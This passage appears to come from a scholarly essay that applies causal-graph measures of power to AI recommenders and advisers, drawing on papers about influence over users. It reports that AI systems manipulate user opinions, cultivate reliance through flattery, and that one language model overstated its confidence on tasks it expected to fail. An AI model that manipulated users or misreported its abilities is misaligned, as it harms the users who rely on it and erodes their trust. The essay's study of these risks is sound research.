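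The response check most closely resembles a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They ask whether the process that actually led to someone's action, such as ordinary deliberation, would have led to a different action if there had been a good enough reason for one. They call this process a mechanism, though it isn't a mechanism node in Kenton and colleagues' sense. If the process responds to reasons in an intelligible pattern, the person has enough control to be responsible. A person acting under hypnosis lacks this control, but the man in Black's story has it because he acted from his own deliberation and Black never interfered.

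Fischer and Ravizza hold fixed what goes on inside B, while the narrower test holds fixed what A does and is ready to do. Both approaches give the same answer for the hypnotised person. For the man in Black's story, Fischer and Ravizza find all the control that responsibility requires, but by the narrower test he has no alternative to complying. These answers are compatible, because B can be at fault for complying even if A had made sure that B would.

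### What an incompatibilist would still find missing

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out the classic argument that determinism rules out free will. Incompatibilists argue that if determinism is true, prior causes necessitate every action, so nobody could have acted otherwise. They also hold that free will requires that one could have acted otherwise, and conclude that nobody has free will if determinism is true. Libertarians accept this reasoning but deny determinism. Compatibilists reply either that people can have alternatives even when prior causes necessitate their actions, or that free will doesn't require alternatives.

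An incompatibilist could accept every result in the table and still deny that any of these people could have refused. The response check shows that the student would refuse if a job paid 60, but not that he could have refused with no job on offer and with his beliefs, mood and brain state exactly as they were. The narrower test keeps A's conduct at its actual setting but still changes B's payoffs. Helen Steward has a stricter idea of agency, on which acting involves a "two-way power" that a person can exercise or not at a given moment while all prior conditions stay the same, so an experimenter can't check for it by changing conditions.

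The graph also can't represent whether B could have chosen otherwise, because its equations determine B's action once the noise is fixed. A deterministic B could therefore pass both checks. If we could replay the same moment many times and B sometimes refused, that would show some indeterminism, but it might only be chance.

Fischer and Ravizza argued that a process which can react to one reason for doing otherwise can react to any, so a process that would react in other circumstances can also react in the actual ones. The man who would eat a red sweet only to save a life makes this hard to believe. Peter van Inwagen argued that a compatibilist account of what "could have" means is only a premise, which the compatibilist still has to defend. His objection applies here too, because calling the narrower test a test of whether B "could have refused" assumes much of what an incompatibilist disputes.

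Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) shows how incompatibilists can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility doesn't require alternatives and still hold that determinism rules out responsibility.

On Christian List's middle position, a person can do whatever is consistent with all the facts about them as an agent, even if the physical facts rule it out. Suppose two physical states of the student's brain both amount to "has heard the threat, wants to pass, dislikes long books", but one leads to reading and the other to refusing. His physical state determines which he does, but the description of him as an agent allows both. Causal graphs of people have about the same level of detail as that description, and they treat the remaining detail as noise. List's kind of possibility is not enough for choice, because a description of a faulty thermostat also allows the heating either to come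 on or to stay off. Choice would also require something like the response check.

Theories of power don't seem to need the incompatibilist's stronger sense of "could have chosen otherwise". If they did, and determinism were true, all power would be force. But the student would still put the book down for a well-paid job, and the chained person would still be in the room. Teachers would still have to make their threats believable, and jailers to check the locks. We would therefore need new words for the difference we now describe with "power" and "force".

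Bachrach and Baratz asked for no more than this. They doubted that asking whether B complied "voluntarily" helps much, although in a footnote to the same article they distinguish power, where B submits voluntarily, from force, where B submits under duress. Hobbes, whom they cite in support, was a determinist. The stronger sense may matter for blame. A court trying someone who collaborated with an occupying army under threat may have to consider whether that person could have refused with everything exactly as it was, but a historian measuring the army's power over the same person can leave that question open.

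## Applying the method to people influenced by AI systems

An AI system that recommends posts or gives advice affects people only through what they believe and do in response. A claim about its power over them therefore depends heavily on whether we draw their responses as chance variables or decisions.

### What a recommender responds to

In the recommendation system that Everitt and colleagues describe, the user's opinion is a chance variable and clicks are the system's utility. The designers want posts that suit each user, but they don't want the system to make users' opinions more extreme so that their clicks become easier to predict.

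Everitt and colleagues ask whether the system has an *instrumental control incentive* over the user's opinion. Roughly, it has one if its choice of post could change its utility just by changing that opinion. A graph allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path leads from the decision through that variable to the utility, as in posts → opinion → clicks. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. The user's new opinion doesn't affect this prediction, so the path and the incentive disappear.

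Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how the company obtained the click model. Suppose a new user would click on a calm post with probability 0.3 and an angry one with probability 0.2, but people who have read many angry posts click on angry ones with probability 0.5. If the company trains the click model on such people, the model predicts 0.5 for angry posts, and the system chooses them. If angry posts had no effect on opinions, these people would click on them with probability 0.2, and the system would choose calm posts.

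The system's policy therefore depends on how opinions respond to posts, even though the ordinary graph has no path from opinion to utility. The path runs through three mechanism nodes:

- H̃, the way a user's opinion responds to posts.
- Ũ, the way predicted clicks depend on the post. The arrow H̃ → Ũ exists because the training data came from users whose opinions had already responded.
- D̃, the system's rule for choosing posts. The arrow Ũ → D̃ is a terminal edge, because predicted clicks are what the system maximises.

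There is no direct arrow H̃ → D̃, because a change in users' reactions makes no difference if the click model stays the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, on this reading, the system influences opinions in a goal-directed way. They say we can trust an incentive analysis based on the ordinary graph only if no mechanisms other than decision mechanisms have incoming arrows.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the click model must predict what the original user would click on, and suggested training it on posts offered individually. In the example, a click model trained this way would predict 0.3 and 0.2 however opinions later changed, so there would be no arrow H̃ → Ũ. The same ordinary graph fits both click models, but the proposal is safe only with the one that predicts the original user's clicks.

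In both versions, H̃ has no incoming arrows, so the user's way of reacting never adapts to anything. This may be reasonable for an opinion, which people don't usually choose, but it is less reasonable for a click.

### A user who learns to distrust the recommender

Suppose the system labels some articles "recommended" and a user decides which ones to read. Half of all articles are good, and the system can tell which. A good article is worth 1 to her and a bad one is worth 0. The time she would spend reading is worth between 0 and 1 to her, with every value equally likely. She knows this value but can't see whether the article is good, so the probability that she reads it equals the probability she assigns to its being good.

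At first, the system labels 90% of good articles and 10% of bad ones. She reads labelled articles with probability 0.9 and unlabelled ones with probability 0.1, so the label has an M of 0.8 over her reading. The company then starts labelling more bad articles because advertisers pay for them.

| Share of bad articles labelled | M if she learns of the change | M if she still trusts the labels |
|---|---|---|
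| 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.80 |

The new arrow runs from the system's labelling rule to her reading rule. It appears for the same reason as in the card game, where a bet told the second player little unless they knew the first player's rule for betting. If she could see whether an article was good before deciding, the labelling rule would no longer matter to her. M can also be negative. If the system labelled 10% of good articles and 90% of bad ones, a label would discourage her from reading the article, and M would be −0.8.

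If the company retrains the system on her clicks, her rule also affects the system's rule. The arrows then form a cycle, and there may be several equilibria with different values of M.

The arrow alone doesn't show that she is deciding, because people may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly everything. We could tell her that from tomorrow an independent editor will choose the labels. If she had stopped reading the labels out of distrust and believes the announcement, she should start reading them again.

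*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an AI adviser. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model always, half the time or never argued for the correct answer, depending on the participant.

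When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, consistently helpful models persuaded them 67% of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude that a model's record made no difference in that case. So the arrow from the adviser's rule to the user's rule seems to appear only when people can learn whether the advice was right.

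Calculating M would also require knowing how often people change their answers without any conversation, so these percentages aren't values of M. Even with feedback, participants adapted imperfectly, because anyone who had concluded that the model was always wrong could have picked the other answer every time.

Some users go further and try to change what the system shows. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared to influence their own and other people's feeds. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users with fixed preferences who commit to a way of engaging, which the platform observes and responds to. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models groups who interact with a suppressed type of content to make the system recommend it more.

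These users resemble the shopkeeper with the hidden camera, who influenced thieves through a policy rather than any single act. A user might skip a video she would enjoy so that her feed stops offering similar ones. An experimenter who holds the recommender's policy fixed removes this reason for skipping, and so could miss what she was trying to do.

### An adviser that people come to rely on

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who repeatedly consults an AI adviser. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The first equation gives the probability of each possible next state of the world:

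P(next state) = (1 − ε) × T₀(next state | current state) + ε × D(next state | current state, message)

T₀ describes what happens when the person acts by default, and D what happens when they do as the message directs. The second equation gives the value of ε in the next round:

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here, η is how much the message builds reliance, for example by flattering the person, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If every message has an η of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, ε approaches 0.1/0.15, or two-thirds. Oberman's example is someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, gradually stops checking them, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone.

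Oberman defines power differently for the adviser and the person:

- The adviser's power is how far its messages could move events from their default course. It is the largest possible difference, over all message policies, between the distributions of states and actions with and without the adviser, giving less weight to later rounds. The difference is measured by *total variation*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.
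- The person's power is the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser sends. For each possible utility function u, this is W = max over the person's plans of the min over message policies of the expected value of u.

Both definitions hold ε fixed at its current level. In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Left alone, they always do the hard task, but the adviser recommends the easy one. If ε is 0.3, the adviser can displace behaviour by 0.3, and the person can guarantee only 0.7 per round.

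If the adviser always recommended the hard task instead, the person would get 1 per round but could still guarantee only 0.7. This resembles Pettit's worry about a watcher who never needs to step in. Oberman cites Pettit's work on freedom to support the definition.

### Is displacement the same as Dahl's power?

Oberman claims that Dahl's definition is a prose version of the definition of the adviser's power, where the default is what B would "otherwise" do and ε is the extent of A's power. This is right in the two-task example, where the recommendation raises the probability of doing the easy task from 0 to ε, so M equals ε.

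In general, if the person would do x with probability d by default and the message directs x, then M = (1 − ε)d + ε − d = ε(1 − d). For Dahl's student Jones, d is 0.01. The threat to fail him had an M of 0.98, which requires an ε of about 0.99. The polite request had an M of 0, which requires an ε of 0, so no single value of ε fits both. Oberman acknowledges that real compliance varies by domain and task, and that a single number is a caricature of it.

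Dahl's M and Oberman's measure both compare what happens with what would otherwise have happened. A second difference between them is that M concerns one act and one response, whereas Oberman's measure takes the largest displacement over all the messages the adviser could send, and so measures what the adviser could do. In a single round, if we compare the adviser's presence with its absence, Oberman's measure gives the largest size M could have for any message and any response.

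### Why the sixteenth round matters

Oberman also asks when an adviser that seeks approval would build reliance. In the numerical example, the most helpful answer earns 1 unit of approval. A message that builds reliance earns only 0.9 but has an η of 0.01. Each round also brings extra approval equal to ε, on the assumption that people who rely on the adviser second-guess it less. Each round counts for 95% as much as the one before, reliance doesn't fade during a session, and ε returns to 0 when the session ends.

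Cultivating in the first round costs 0.1 and brings an extra 0.01 in every later round.

- In a session of 15 rounds, the gain is 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097, so cultivating doesn't pay.
- In a session of 16 rounds, one more term raises the gain to 0.102, so it does.

The switch is sharp, but its immediate effect is tiny. In a session of 16 rounds, cultivating is worthwhile only in the first round, so ε never exceeds 0.01. The danger is greater in a relationship with no resets. With the same numbers, Oberman's formulas imply that the adviser does best by cultivating for 64 rounds, which raises ε to about 0.47 and leaves the person able to guarantee only about 0.53 per round.

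### Following advice and learning from it

In Oberman's model, the person is partly a decision-maker and partly a chance variable. When they don't follow the advice, they can choose their own plan, and the best plan changes if the hard task stops being worthwhile. But whether they follow the advice depends on a biased coin. If we announced that the adviser was malicious, the coin's bias, ε, would stay the same. Following advice therefore fails the response check in the narrower test of whether B could have refused. Oberman acknowledges this, calling the dynamics mechanical. They are meant to give guarantees that hold however good or bad the advice is.

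The model also assumes that the person's own plan doesn't depend on the messages. As Oberman says, this leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own, such as a driver who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and takes another route.

The omission matters for M. Suppose one of two roads is jammed each morning, with equal probability, and the adviser has always recommended the clear one. Ann does whatever the adviser recommends. Ben takes the recommended road because he considers the recommendation good evidence that the road is clear. If we compare recommending the left road with recommending the right one, M over taking the left road is 1 for both Ann and Ben.

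The adviser then starts recommending the jammed road, and Ann and Ben both find out. Ann keeps following the advice, so her M is still 1. Ben now takes the other road every day, so his M is −1 and he never gets stuck. Ann fits Oberman's model with an ε of 1, but no value of ε fits Ben.

Oberman proves that a person who can use the messages can guarantee at least as much as one who can't, since they could always ignore the messages. The model's upper limits on the lost guarantee therefore still hold for people like Ben, though they may overstate his loss. Oberman leaves open whether Ben's guarantee would always fall as ε rises. The model can also understate influence, because a driver who never obeys directions may still take a detour if the adviser falsely reports that a bridge is closed.

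The experiments by Jones and colleagues fit the model better when people get no feedback. With feedback, reliance depended strongly on accuracy, which Oberman's second equation leaves out. Reliance also tended to start high and fall as people saw mistakes, rather than grow with use. But five conversations can't show what happens over a year. Flattery was also the strategy most associated with successful persuasion, which fits the idea that some messages build more reliance than others.

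Oberman studies two safeguards, a cap on ε and regular resets. A cap limits how much of the guarantee the person can lose, and frequent enough resets remove the adviser's incentive to cultivate reliance. Neither undoes changes the adviser has already caused. The experiments suggest a third safeguard, showing people promptly whether the advice was right. The model can't represent the benefits of this feedback because accuracy has no effect on ε.

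Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) make the opposite assumption in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They reward AI agents for sending messages that change what other agents do. The listeners learn to act only from their own rewards, so Jaques and colleagues expect a message to influence them only if it is useful, but that inference wouldn't hold for Ann.

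### A user who decides whether to delegate

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models the user as a decision-maker throughout. An AI agent reports high or low confidence that it can do a task, and the user either pays it to try or does the work herself. Suppose success is worth 10, doing the work costs her 4 and the agent's fee is 1. Doing it herself gives her 6, so she should delegate if she thinks the agent's chance of success is above 0.7.

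The agent gets its fee even if it fails, so it may exaggerate. The user doesn't know how honest or able it is, but updates her beliefs from its reports and results. In the final round, her beliefs can support three kinds of behaviour:

- If she distrusts the agent, she never delegates, so reporting high rather than low confidence has an M of 0.
- If her trust is conditional, she delegates only when the agent reports high confidence, so M is 1.
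- If she trusts it blindly, she delegates whatever it reports, so M is 0 again.

M is therefore the same whether the user ignores the agent or trusts it blindly. Comparing her behaviour with and without the agent separates these cases, because removing the agent would change her behaviour only if she trusts it blindly.

The user sees how well the agent performs only if she delegates to it. If the agent improves after she has stopped delegating, she gets no evidence of the improvement, so her failure to respond doesn't show that she isn't deciding.

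Making decisions doesn't fully protect her either. Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that this way of reporting eliminates 68% of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71% comes from information missing from the reports, which even the most sophisticated user could not recover.

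Other recent models add more people or systems. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) models a platform that advises several users at once. A driver might ignore a suggested side road if she expects everyone else to have received the same suggestion, so M over her depends on what she thinks the others will do. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an adviser tries to move a person's decision towards its own target, but the person may also consult an outside AI system. The person's trust in the adviser affects how much the outside system's advice matters.

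### An AI system that aims to increase human power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose giving AI systems the objective of increasing human power. For each goal a person might have, they calculate the probability that the person would attain it, giving less weight to later success. They combine these values into a score in bits. A person who could attain any one of four goals with certainty would have log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power.

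This calculation requires a rule for how people act when they have each goal, and Heitzig and Potham assume one. In their examples, people either choose better actions more often than worse ones or choose the best action except for occasional random mistakes. Heitzig and Potham therefore assume that the person is a decision-maker rather than testing for it.

Heitzig and Potham assume that people can't observe the AI system's policy and so don't choose the best response to it, but do adapt to its past behaviour. A user could learn to distrust the system this way. The graph would show this with arrows between ordinary variables, from the system's past acts to the user's present ones, and wouldn't need an arrow from the system's policy to the user's.

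They add beliefs about the system's future behaviour when they consider binding commitments, which help people plan. They also warn that the system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people attain more goals. The deception would then raise those people's score.

Their measure can also differ sharply from Oberman's. Suppose a person always follows an adviser that always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway. Heitzig and Potham would count the goals the person attains under the adviser's actual policy, while Oberman would count what the person could secure if the adviser sent the worst possible messages, which is nothing in the two-task example.

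### A checklist for claims about power over users

1. Say who A is. A trained model, a model that its developer keeps retraining, and the company that runs it may respond differently to users.
2. Name A's act, the user's response and the alternative to the act. "No label" and "no recommender" are different baselines and may give different values of M.
3. Set the act at random. Recommenders choose posts to suit each user, so comparing people who saw different posts can mistake their existing tastes for an effect.
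4. Change what the user's response leads to, and make sure the user knows and believes it. If nothing happens, try a consequence the user might care about more.
5. Change how the system chooses its messages, and measure M again after users have had a chance to find out.
6. See what users do with advice they know to be wrong. This helps distinguish people who simply follow advice from those who draw their own conclusions from it.
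7. Check whether the user could refuse while the system's conduct stays the same, and report what refusing would cost.
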